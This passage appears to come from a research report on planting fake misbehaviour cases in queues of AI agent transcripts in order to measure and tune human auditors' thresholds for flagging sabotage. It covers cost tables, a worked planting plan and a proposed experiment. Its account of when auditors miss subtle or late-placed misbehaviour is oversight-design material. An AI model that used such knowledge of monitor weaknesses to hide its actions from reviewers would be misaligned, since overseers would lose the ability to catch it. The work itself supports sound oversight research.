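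Recognising planted cases can also make a change in auditors' thresholds look more general than it is. People can use separate thresholds when a visible feature divides the cases into groups, and a clumsy edit is one such feature. Auditors who get feedback on planted cases may learn that transcripts with a certain kind of inconsistency usually contain misbehaviour. They could start flagging those transcripts on slight evidence and judge all the others as before. The hit rate on planted cases would rise, and the organisation might wrongly conclude that its auditors had become more willing to flag real misbehaviour.

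Experiments by Becker and colleagues show that the benefit of planting can be narrow. Students looked for two rare targets, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. The researchers then added 50 trials that always contained a target and gave feedback on them. (The researchers call these "probe trials", but the trials correspond to planted cases, not to the fixed borderline cases that measure a threshold.) When all 50 contained the same target, students found that target more often in the ordinary trials but got no better at finding the other.

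Eye-tracking in a further experiment, where 80% of the planted trials contained the same letter, suggests why. Students looked first at shapes that resembled that letter. The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not examine more items before giving up, and they were no more likely to recognise a target once they looked at it. An auditor who has learned what planted cases look like might similarly check first for signs of editing and overlook misbehaviour that lacks those signs.

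Benign look-alikes need to go through the same process as planted misbehaviour. If the organisation edits every transcript that contains planted misbehaviour but takes its look-alikes straight from the archive, auditors can get a perfect score by detecting the edits.

### Testing whether auditors can tell

A simple check is to ask auditors to guess which cases were planted and see whether they do better than chance. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognising none of the planted mammograms, but asking people to guess may reveal suspicions they would not otherwise have mentioned.

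A test of whether auditors can tell planted cases from real ones is fairer if it uses equal numbers of planted and confirmed real cases of similar subtlety. If it mixes planted misbehaviour with ordinary transcripts instead, auditors can do well by answering "planted" whenever they see misbehaviour, since most of the misbehaviour in the queue is planted. An organisation with too few real cases can use harmless sessions and ask auditors which ones someone has edited.

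With 40 cases, half of them planted, an auditor who guesses which are planted gets 20 right on average and has only about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more. But a serious problem can easily go undetected when only one auditor is tested. An auditor who recognises 40% of the planted cases and guesses about everything else will be right about 70% of the planted cases and 50% of the real ones, or 60% overall, and will reach 26 only about three times in ten. If ten such auditors each judge a different set of 40 cases, the equivalent mark is 217 out of 400, and their combined score will almost always reach it.

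The same answers provide an estimate of r. If auditors call a share A of the planted cases "planted" and a share B of the real ones, then:

r = (A − B) / (1 − B)

With A at 70% and B at 50%, r is 40%, as it should be. This estimate may overstate how much auditors recognise while working, because the question makes them look for flaws. The screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues rated 14% of images as artificial in general, but found flaws in 24% when they rated specific kinds of flaw. The test should therefore come after auditors submit their verdicts, and should be rare enough that they don't get into the habit of looking for plants.

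### What to tell auditors

Screeners at the airport knew that the projections measured their performance, and auditors should probably know about planting too. They will find out as soon as they get feedback on a planted case. If the organisation had concealed the programme, they might then doubt the honesty of its other instructions and feedback. The organisation can tell auditors that it plants cases, how it will use the scores and roughly how much misbehaviour to expect, and reveal that a particular case was planted only after the auditor has given a verdict on it.

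Openness about planted cases creates a risk that auditors will dismiss a real case as a test. If a queue contains 50 planted cases of a wiped database for every real one, an auditor who assumes that any wiped database is a test will be right 50 times out of 51, so experience will do little to correct the assumption. The auditor may then write a careless explanation, wait until the end of the day to report the case or not report it at all. The assumption does no harm if the auditor still flags the case and everyone responds as usual. To prevent careless or missing reports, the organisation can require the same report for every flag and have an investigator, not the auditor, check the flagged case against the list of planted cases. None of the airport studies measured how often screeners dismiss real threats as tests.

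People can also mistake feedback for an all-clear. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no projection. They recommend frequent covert tests, which lead screeners to expect threats that the software did not create. An auditor who flags a real transcript and then reads "this was not a planted case" could likewise take the message as a correction. A safer message would state that the flag has gone to an investigator. While auditors wait for the result of the investigation, they should not count the flag as a false alarm.

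### The effect of the previous case

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2002), in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, studied how one item affects judgments of the next. They played ten students a series of tones at ten pitches. The five lowest belonged to one category and the five highest to the other, and students saw the right answer after each tone. Students categorised the two tones on either side of the boundary, 5 and 6, more accurately after a distant tone from the opposite category than after a distant tone from the same one. For example, they did better on tone 6 after tone 1 than after tone 10. In a second experiment with simple shapes, the effect was about half as large.

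The researchers think that people rely partly on the difference between one item and the next, repeating the previous category if the difference is small and switching if it is large. In a random series of ten evenly spaced items, someone who remembered only the previous item and its category could get 85% right this way. But the strategy fails when tone 6 follows tone 10, because the large drop in pitch suggests a change of category even though both tones are in the same one.

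In an audit queue, the two categories are harmless and misbehaviour, and a subtle case lies just on the misbehaviour side of the boundary. If auditors compare cases in this way, what they have just read should have these effects:

| Previous case | Next case is subtle misbehaviour | Next case is a benign look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant misbehaviour | More likely to miss it | More likely to pass it correctly |
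| Plainly harmless | More likely to flag it correctly | More likely to raise a false alarm |

A blatant case would therefore act like a brief rise in the threshold, and a plainly harmless one like a brief fall. The stabilisation process that Treisman and Williams proposed predicts the same pattern.

Blatant cases would usually lower the overall hit rate for subtle cases only slightly. Suppose that 5% of the transcripts are blatant cases in random positions, and that an auditor catches 50% of subtle cases normally but only 30% right after a blatant one. The overall hit rate for subtle cases is then 49%. The effect matters more when an organisation places its test cases deliberately. If it always put a subtle case directly after a blatant one, it would measure a hit rate of 30% and conclude that its auditors were much less likely to flag subtle cases than they normally are.

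It is unclear whether the same thing happens when each case takes an hour to read and the auditor might take a break before the next. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, seemed more alert just after a visible failure, not less. An organisation could test this by placing matched subtle cases and look-alikes after both blatant and harmless transcripts. Until then, randomising which transcripts come before each probe case guards against an effect in either direction.

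### Bursts of common targets

An organisation can concentrate planted cases in short bursts with feedback, rather than scattering them, in the hope that auditors will keep a lower threshold when they return to a queue where misbehaviour is rare. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tried this with newly trained airport officers, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rays. Weapons appeared in at most 5% of the bags in the first three sets, half of the bags in the fourth, which came with feedback, and at most 5% again in the fifth. Officers detected weapons better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Their threshold was lower in the fifth set than in the first three.

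Practice may explain part of the improvement on the last set. That set also came right after the burst, so the study can't show whether the lower threshold would have lasted until the next day.

Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) provides better evidence on how long the effect lasts. Users of the image-labelling platform DiagnosUs judged whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up 20% or 50% of each block, and users got feedback on either every image or none. Because many people completed several blocks over six days, Wolfe could examine 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

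After a block with feedback, people had a lower threshold in the next block if half of the images had shown melanomas, and a higher one if 20% had. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block's threshold.

The effect was just as strong in the last 40 images of the second block as in the first 40. Wolfe had expected it to weaken, because earlier work suggested that people base their threshold on the last two or three dozen items. The effect also showed no sign of fading with the time between blocks, and was still present among blocks more than two hours apart. Wolfe compares it to learning a fact, which people don't forget within hours.

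There is little evidence about effects beyond a day, because 84% of the pairs were less than a day apart. Each second block was also short and used the same kind of image as the first. Wolfe doesn't know whether a block of 80 images would affect a whole day's work, or whether training on one task would change the threshold for another. An organisation that uses bursts would have to track its auditors' responses to probe cases to learn how often to repeat the bursts.

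### Even spacing, random placement or bursts

Becker and colleagues compared a burst of planted trials with scattered ones. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. Some students also got a burst of 50 trials halfway through, half of them with a T and all with feedback. Others got 50 extra trials scattered at random among the rest, all with a T and with feedback. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra trials. The two arrangements helped about equally, though the burst used only half as many planted targets.

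False alarms were rare throughout and did not increase, so the researchers could not calculate thresholds. False alarms would probably be more of a problem in an audit, because a deleted test can have an innocent explanation, whereas a T is hard to mistake for anything else once someone looks at it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the bursts Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 did increase false alarms.

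In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, scattered planted trials also helped without feedback, but only for the target that appeared in most of them. This seems to conflict with Wolfe's finding that blocks without feedback had no lasting effect, but Wolfe measured performance in the next block, whereas Becker and colleagues measured it while the planted trials were still appearing. Unannounced planted cases may therefore help only while the organisation keeps planting them.

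An organisation that scatters its planted cases should avoid regular intervals. If every twentieth transcript is planted, auditors who get feedback may notice the pattern and read the 19 transcripts between tests less carefully. If each transcript instead has an independent 5% chance of being planted, auditors can't use one planted case to predict the next, but about one in 20 gaps will last more than 60 transcripts. Putting exactly one planted case at a random place in each batch of 20 would prevent such long gaps, but an auditor who found it early could relax for the rest of the batch. Varying the number from batch to batch, and sometimes planting none, would make this less tempting.

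| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | Steady supply of data and no long gaps | Auditors who get feedback can learn the schedule |
| Random placement | Auditors can't predict the next planted case | Some long gaps, and uneven numbers from week to week |
| Burst with feedback | Can lower the threshold after the burst ends, with fewer planted cases | Doesn't measure ordinary performance, and may raise false alarms |

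Auditors will easily notice a burst of planted cases, so the organisation may as well announce it as practice. Auditors then have no reason to keep suspecting tests when they return to their ordinary work. The cases must still resemble real misbehaviour for the practice to be useful.

The main obstacle is time. People can judge 80 pictures of skin in a few minutes, but 80 transcripts at an hour each would take two working weeks. A burst of short excerpts, each containing the few steps an auditor needs to judge, would fit into an afternoon. Excerpts could teach auditors how little evidence the organisation requires for a flag, but not how to find that evidence in a long record. No study has tested whether a threshold learned on excerpts carries over to full transcripts.

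## A worked planting plan and the signs that it is failing

Suppose 20 auditors review 1,000 agent transcripts a week, of which 20 contain real misbehaviour, all of it subtle. The plan below is an untested illustration that adds 50 planted cases and 50 benign look-alikes to this queue. No organisation appears to have published results from such a programme with AI transcripts, so the evidence for each choice comes from other tasks, and several of the numbers are guesses.

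### What goes into the queue

| Added each week | Number | Reason | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant planted cases | 10 | People used to hard searches can overlook an obvious target | That ten are enough |
| Intermediate planted cases | 15 | They show where the hit rate starts to fall | Their number, and their effect on auditors |
| Subtle planted cases | 25 | Replacing blatant cases with subtle ones should lower the threshold | That auditors respond as the calculations predict |
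| Benign look-alikes | 50 | Labellers who got balanced feedback missed fewer rare targets | That this works when feedback is rare |

The planted cases amount to 5% of the real transcripts, a common rate in other fields. Exam boards in England and Wales slip pre-marked answers, called seeds, into the work of examiners who mark on screen. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, gives about 5% as the typical rate. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a city crime laboratory, disguises test samples as police evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory aimed for 5% of each section's monthly casework, to keep the workload manageable and collect enough results to calculate error rates. Neither report tested how the rate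 affects anyone's threshold, so they offer only a precedent for 5%.

An announced test would be cheaper, but it would probably overstate how well the auditors perform. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which American laboratories made more false negatives and more false positives on disguised samples than on declared ones. The increase in both suggests that people took greater care when they knew they were being tested, not that they moved their thresholds. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that researchers have criticised declared tests as too easy.

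Ten of the subtle cases and ten of the look-alikes are probe cases from a fixed library. Each auditor reads about one probe a week, so a library of 52 lasts about a year before anyone sees a repeat. Auditors get no feedback on probes. They learn the right answer to each of the other 80 added cases, half of which are harmless, after giving their verdict.

Those 80 cases make up 7% of what auditors read, compared with a third in the experiment by Epping and colleagues, so the effect here could be much weaker. The plan also doesn't depend on feedback making auditors more skilled. In the sabotage study, Shenoy and colleagues found no clear improvement as auditors completed more audits with feedback, although few did enough audits to settle the question.

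In half of the subtle cases, the evidence should appear in the second half of the transcript. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which researchers secretly inserted a target while people were searching. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up sooner on displays with no target, in one experiment more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people who saw ordinary displays. The average time to find a target affected when people gave up, but its variability did not. So one late fault among many early ones would probably do little to keep auditors reading.

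Each auditor reads 55 transcripts a week, of which two or three are planted. At that rate, an auditor needs 40 weeks to read 100 planted cases, the number that gave a rough comparison between airport screeners. The plan can track the team from month to month, but it can't fairly rank individuals more than about once a year. Exam boards sometimes stop an examiner from marking after failures on planted scripts, but this plan would produce too little data to justify suspending an auditor in the same way.

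### Setting the target threshold

Suppose an investigator needs four hours to clear a false alarm, and a missed case takes 120 hours to put right later. A miss is then as bad as 30 false alarms. Real misbehaviour occurs in 2% of transcripts, and d' is 1 for subtle cases, as in the earlier examples. The cost formula gives a best threshold, k, of 0.99. At that threshold, auditors catch 10 of the 20 real cases and flag 16% of the harmless transcripts, or about 158 a week.

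The formula should use the prevalence of real misbehaviour, not the 6.4% that auditors see after the organisation adds planted cases, because missing a planted case harms nobody.

Many organisations would struggle to say what a miss costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, faces a similar problem in judging whether AI tools save time, since a tool can speed up work while letting more errors through. Lijo's solution is to calculate how costly an escaped error must be before the decision flips, and let readers compare that figure with their own stakes. The same approach works for thresholds:

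| Lowering the threshold | Extra real cases caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.50 to 1.05 | 3.4 | 78 | 23 |
| From 1.05 to 0.50 | 4.2 | 158 | 37 |

Managers who can't quantify how bad a miss is may still be able to say whether they would accept 23 false alarms to prevent one miss. If they would accept 23 but not 37, the threshold should be near 1.05.

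### Too many subtle cases, or too many blatant ones

The next table shows how the mix affects auditors who consider a miss 14 times as bad as a false alarm and adapt perfectly to their queue. It uses a d' of 2 for intermediate cases and 3 for blatant ones. Every row except the first includes the 50 look-alikes, which the calculation treats as average harmless transcripts.

| Planted cases | Best threshold, k | Planted cases caught | Real cases caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
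|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | – | 5 | 39 |
| 40 blatant, 5 intermediate, 5 subtle | 1.20 | 89% | 8 | 114 |
| 10 blatant, 15 intermediate, 25 subtle (the plan) | 0.82 | 75% | 11 | 203 |
| 50 subtle | 0.55 | 67% | 13 | 285 |

Of the three planted mixes, the mostly blatant one gives auditors their highest score on planted cases, 89%, but they also catch the least real misbehaviour with it, missing 12 of the 20 real cases. A manager who wanted a good score would choose this mix.

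Planting only subtle cases catches the most misbehaviour, but it would also produce 285 false alarms, which would take 1,140 hours to investigate. That is about twice as long as the auditors would spend reading the whole queue at half an hour per transcript. Investigators would fall behind, and auditors might respond by flagging less, which would undo the benefit.

The plan takes a middle course but still lowers the threshold too far, to 0.82 against a target of 0.99, and it produces 203 false alarms where the target allows 158. The reason to start there anyway is that real auditors probably won't adapt fully to the mix, so their threshold should settle between 0.82 and the 1.75 they would use without planted cases. That is a guess, and the first month's results should replace it.

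Instructions and planted cases can also shift auditors' thresholds in the same direction. Suppose the organisation tells its auditors that a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, and they apply that ratio to a queue where 6.4% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. Their best threshold falls to 0.14, and they flag about 435 harmless transcripts a week. The organisation should therefore include the real rate of misbehaviour in its instructions and ask auditors to judge by that rate.

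That figure has to be about right. Lijo tested an AI reviewer that checked the figures in short briefs written by another AI. When the instructions gave a tenth of the writer's true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. The test used a single AI model with explicit costs in its prompt, so people may react less sharply.

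### What the plan costs

How long the 100 extra transcripts take depends on how closely auditors read. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists checked errors that AI judges had flagged in agent transcripts, averaging about 20 minutes for customer-service sessions and 30 for data-science code. They only had to confirm or reject what the AI had marked, so finding unmarked faults would take longer. In *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts with labelled errors, annotators went through every step and took 30 to 40 minutes. Shenoy and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for a full research project.

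| Time per transcript | Extra reading per week |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| 40 minutes | 67 hours |
| 90 minutes | 150 hours |

At 30 minutes per transcript, the extra reading adds 2.5 hours to each auditor's week. Auditors could instead use the same 50 hours to read 100 real transcripts a second time, which might catch more. When Shenoy and colleagues pooled three 30-minute reports on the same sabotaged project, they received 39% of the available credit for identifying major sabotage, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. The pooled score assumes that someone could pick out the correct diagnoses from the three reports.

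The plan also needs staff time to make the cases. If five auditors read each case before the organisation retires it, the plan needs about 20 new cases a week. *TRAIL* needed about two hours to label and check each transcript, including four rounds of verification. At that rate, 20 cases would take 40 hours a week, not counting the time to write the faults. Houston's targets for 2018 totalled about 70 test cases a month, fewer than the 87 this plan needs, and Hundl and colleagues conclude that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

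The extra false alarms take far more time than the reading or the preparation. Compared with a queue without planted cases, the plan catches about seven more real cases a week and raises about 164 more false alarms, which take some 650 hours to investigate. Including 50 hours of reading and 80 hours of preparation, each extra catch takes about 113 hours, only slightly less than the 120 hours lost to each miss.

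If clear instructions alone could bring auditors to the target threshold, each extra catch would take only about 86 hours. The planted cases are therefore mainly useful for showing whether the instructions worked. An organisation that finds its auditors close to the target could then plant fewer cases, though it would take longer to notice a change in their threshold.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely causes | Response |
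|---|---|---|
| Overall hits rise while hits on subtle cases fall | The planted set has become more blatant and the threshold has risen, or auditors stop reading early | Restore the share of subtle cases; if auditors miss mainly late faults, require checks of the whole record |
| False alarms rise along with hits | The threshold has fallen, because of the mix, the feedback or the instructions | Compare false alarms with the target; if there are too many, replace some subtle cases with intermediate ones |
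| Auditors recognise planted cases | Traces of editing, reused cases or a predictable schedule | Find out what gave the cases away, retire them and correct the hit rate |
| Flags cluster after feedback | Auditors lower their threshold for a while, or hunt for the kind of fault they have just missed | Give feedback in batches, and keep probes away from it |
| Judgments of probe cases drift | A new mix, fatigue, remembered probes or new staff | Rule out the other causes before changing the mix |

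Small changes in auditors' hit and false-alarm rates are weak evidence that the plan is failing, because they could be due to chance. In four weeks, the plan produces 100 judgments of subtle planted cases and 200 of look-alikes. The hit rate on subtle cases has to change by about 14 percentage points from one four-week period to the next before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If auditors flag about a fifth of the look-alikes, the false-alarm rate has to change by about 8 points. The probes produce only 40 judgments of each kind in four weeks, so it makes sense to review them every three months. Even with these thresholds, if each of five signs has a 5% chance of appearing by luck at each four-weekly check, the organisation will get about three false warnings a year.

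The first sign is a falling hit rate on subtle cases, which is easy to miss because the overall hit rate can rise at the same time. If the planted cases gradually shifted from the plan's mix to the mostly blatant one, the overall rate would rise from 75% to 89% while the rate for subtle cases fell from 57% to 42%. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because staff who replace worn-out cases may find blatant ones quicker to write, or may decide that the cases auditors keep failing are unfair and drop them. Rhead and colleagues warn that exam boards could easily make marking look better by removing good seeds with high failure rates, and that a set with too many difficult seeds makes ordinary marking look worse than it is. Half of this plan's cases are subtle by design, so its overall hit rate is a poor guide to performance on real work.

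Auditors sometimes fail a planted case because the case is unfair. Rhead and colleagues note that when the mark examiners most often give a seed differs from the official one, the official mark may be wrong. If most auditors don't flag a planted case that the grading panel considered easy, someone should check the answer before blaming the auditors.

A rise in hits and false alarms together means the threshold has fallen, which may be what the organisation wanted. It becomes a problem when the false alarms exceed the target or the investigators' capacity. The look-alikes are useful for spotting the change but not for predicting the workload, because auditors will flag a larger share of them than of ordinary harmless transcripts. The total number of flags on real transcripts is a better guide.

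Small clues can give away a planted case. Analysts in Houston recognised 51 of the 861 completed cases in which they did not already know they were being tested. Some had noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer. Others found a gun from the laboratory's own collection, or fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. In transcripts, the clues might be unusually tidy file names or several sessions with the same timestamp.

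Houston gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each test they correctly identified and charged them a dollar for each wrong guess. Analysts had to explain their reasons, which helped staff make better samples. But Hundl and colleagues report that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. For auditing, that drawback seems to outweigh the better samples, because an auditor who is hunting for tests may apply a different threshold to everything that doesn't look like one. Auditors could instead record any suspicion, with a reason, after giving their verdict and without a reward. The 51 cases are only the ones that analysts reported, so an occasional guessing test is still necessary.

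The organisation can check for clustering after feedback by comparing the flag rate in the ten transcripts after a feedback message with the rate at other times. Some clustering is expected, and it may last, as the effect of feedback did in Wolfe's skin-lesion study. Weekly summaries might have a weaker effect than immediate answers, although Caruso and colleagues had little evidence on delayed feedback. An organisation that relies on feedback to lower the threshold may lose some of the benefit by batching it.

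Drift in the probe judgments has more possible causes than the other signs. In *Face matching in a long task*, people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They became steadily more inclined to say yes, the answer that lets an impostor through, and breaks and changes of desk did not maintain their accuracy. If auditors tire in a similar way, they will pass more probes late in the day than early on, regardless of the mix. Auditors may also remember the probes, a concern Rhead and colleagues raise about reused seeds. New auditors can't remember old probes, so drift only among long-serving staff suggests that they remember the probes, although a slow change in their standards would look the same. Adding some new probes of the same difficulty would help to distinguish the two.

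### The missing experiment

These signs can alert an organisation to a change in thresholds, but they can't establish how subtlety affects auditors, because so much else changes in a working queue. The closest experiment used animals. *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task* alternated blocks of easily heard sounds with blocks of sounds that were harder to detect, and the animals made more false alarms in the hard blocks. A lower threshold can explain the increase, but the faintness of the sounds can't do so directly, because a false alarm happens when there is no sound. The result is encouraging but far from decisive evidence about auditors, who spend much longer on each case and have to weigh reasons as well as detect something.

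An experiment could give one group of participants mostly blatant planted cases and another group mostly subtle ones, with feedback for half of each group. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, used a similar design that crossed three levels of feedback with three levels of prevalence. The experiment proposed here would keep prevalence constant and vary subtlety instead.

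Each participant could read 60 transcripts of about ten minutes each. Forty would establish the mix, and 20 of those would contain misbehaviour. In the mostly blatant group, 16 of these 20 cases would be blatant and 4 subtle. In the mostly subtle group, 4 would be blatant and 16 subtle. The other 20 transcripts would be probes, which would be the same for everyone. Ten would contain borderline misbehaviour and ten would be harmless. Participants would start the probes only after reading 20 transcripts from their mix, and would get no feedback on them. AISI suggests taking material from settings such as SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks for studying sabotage by AI agents.

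All participants should know that half of the transcripts contain misbehaviour. Otherwise, some of them would learn the prevalence as well as the mix from feedback, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. At the end, participants would read one-line descriptions of the acts in the probes and say whether they would flag each one.

The main theories make different predictions about the mostly blatant group, compared with the mostly subtle one:

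| Account | Misbehaviour probes | Harmless probes | Effect of feedback on the difference | One-line descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Fewer flags | Fewer flags | Larger with feedback | No difference |
| Range-frequency theory | Fewer flags | Fewer flags | The same or smaller with feedback | Fewer flags |
| Anchoring | More flags, mainly after a blatant case | More flags, mainly after a blatant case | No clear prediction | More flags, if the effect lasts |
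| No effect | No difference | No difference | None | No difference |

The single-threshold account and range-frequency theory make the same predictions for the probes, so only the last two columns can separate them. Under the single-threshold account, auditors adjust to how strong the evidence of misbehaviour usually is, and feedback helps them learn this. A one-line description removes any doubt about what happened, so the mix should not affect how auditors judge it. Under range-frequency theory, auditors compare cases with one another, which they can do without feedback. A deleted test should then seem milder after a run of wiped databases, even in a one-line description, as lesser wrongs did for Parducci's students.

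Auditors who stop reading early could produce the same results that either explanation predicts, so the researchers should again place the evidence early in half of the misbehaviour probes and late in the other half.

### How many judgments it would take

In the earlier example of three mixes, auditors caught 69% of subtle cases when all the misbehaviour was subtle and 48% when half of it was blatant. An experiment with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it really is that large. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments it needs for each mix is:

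n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.69, p₂ is 0.48 and p is their average, 0.585, which gives about 85 judgments per mix, or between three and four weeks at 25 judgments a week for each mix. A 21-point difference is reasonable to plan for. If participants adapted perfectly to the mixes proposed here, they would catch 62% of subtle cases in one group and 36% in the other, a difference of 26 points, so the experiment could still detect the effect if they adapted about four-fifths as much.

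The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but one auditor's judgments tend to resemble each other, because some people are stricter than others. If each auditor judges m probes, and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is ρ ("rho"), the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten probes per person and a guessed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the experiment needs about 162 judgments per mix, or 17 people in each group.

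Adding auditors helps much more than collecting extra judgments from the same few people. An organisation that divided its own 20 auditors into two groups of ten would need 510 judgments per mix, or 51 from each auditor. At 25 judgments a week for each mix, this would take about 20 weeks instead of three or four. Switching each auditor from one mix to the other would reduce the number of judgments needed, because each person would serve as their own comparison, but auditors could carry a threshold learned under the first mix into the second.

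The harmless probes need slightly more people. Detecting the example's drop in the false-alarm rate from 31% to 15% takes about 107 independent judgments per mix, or 21 people in each group after the same correction. Leaving them out to save time would be a mistake, because without the harmless probes the researchers could not tell a higher threshold from lower sensitivity.

With 42 participants at ten hours each, the basic comparison would take 420 hours. Testing whether feedback changes the effect of the mix would take about 130 people and 1,300 hours, because detecting a 21-point change in the effect would require four times as many judgments of misbehaviour probes. The one-line descriptions take only a few minutes per person, so a smaller study could start with those.

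A study that found no difference between mixes could also have missed a real one. With 85 independent judgments per mix and identical observed hit rates, the true rates could still differ by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. In the 1,000-transcript queue, a difference that large would mean catching three more or three fewer of the 20 real cases each week.
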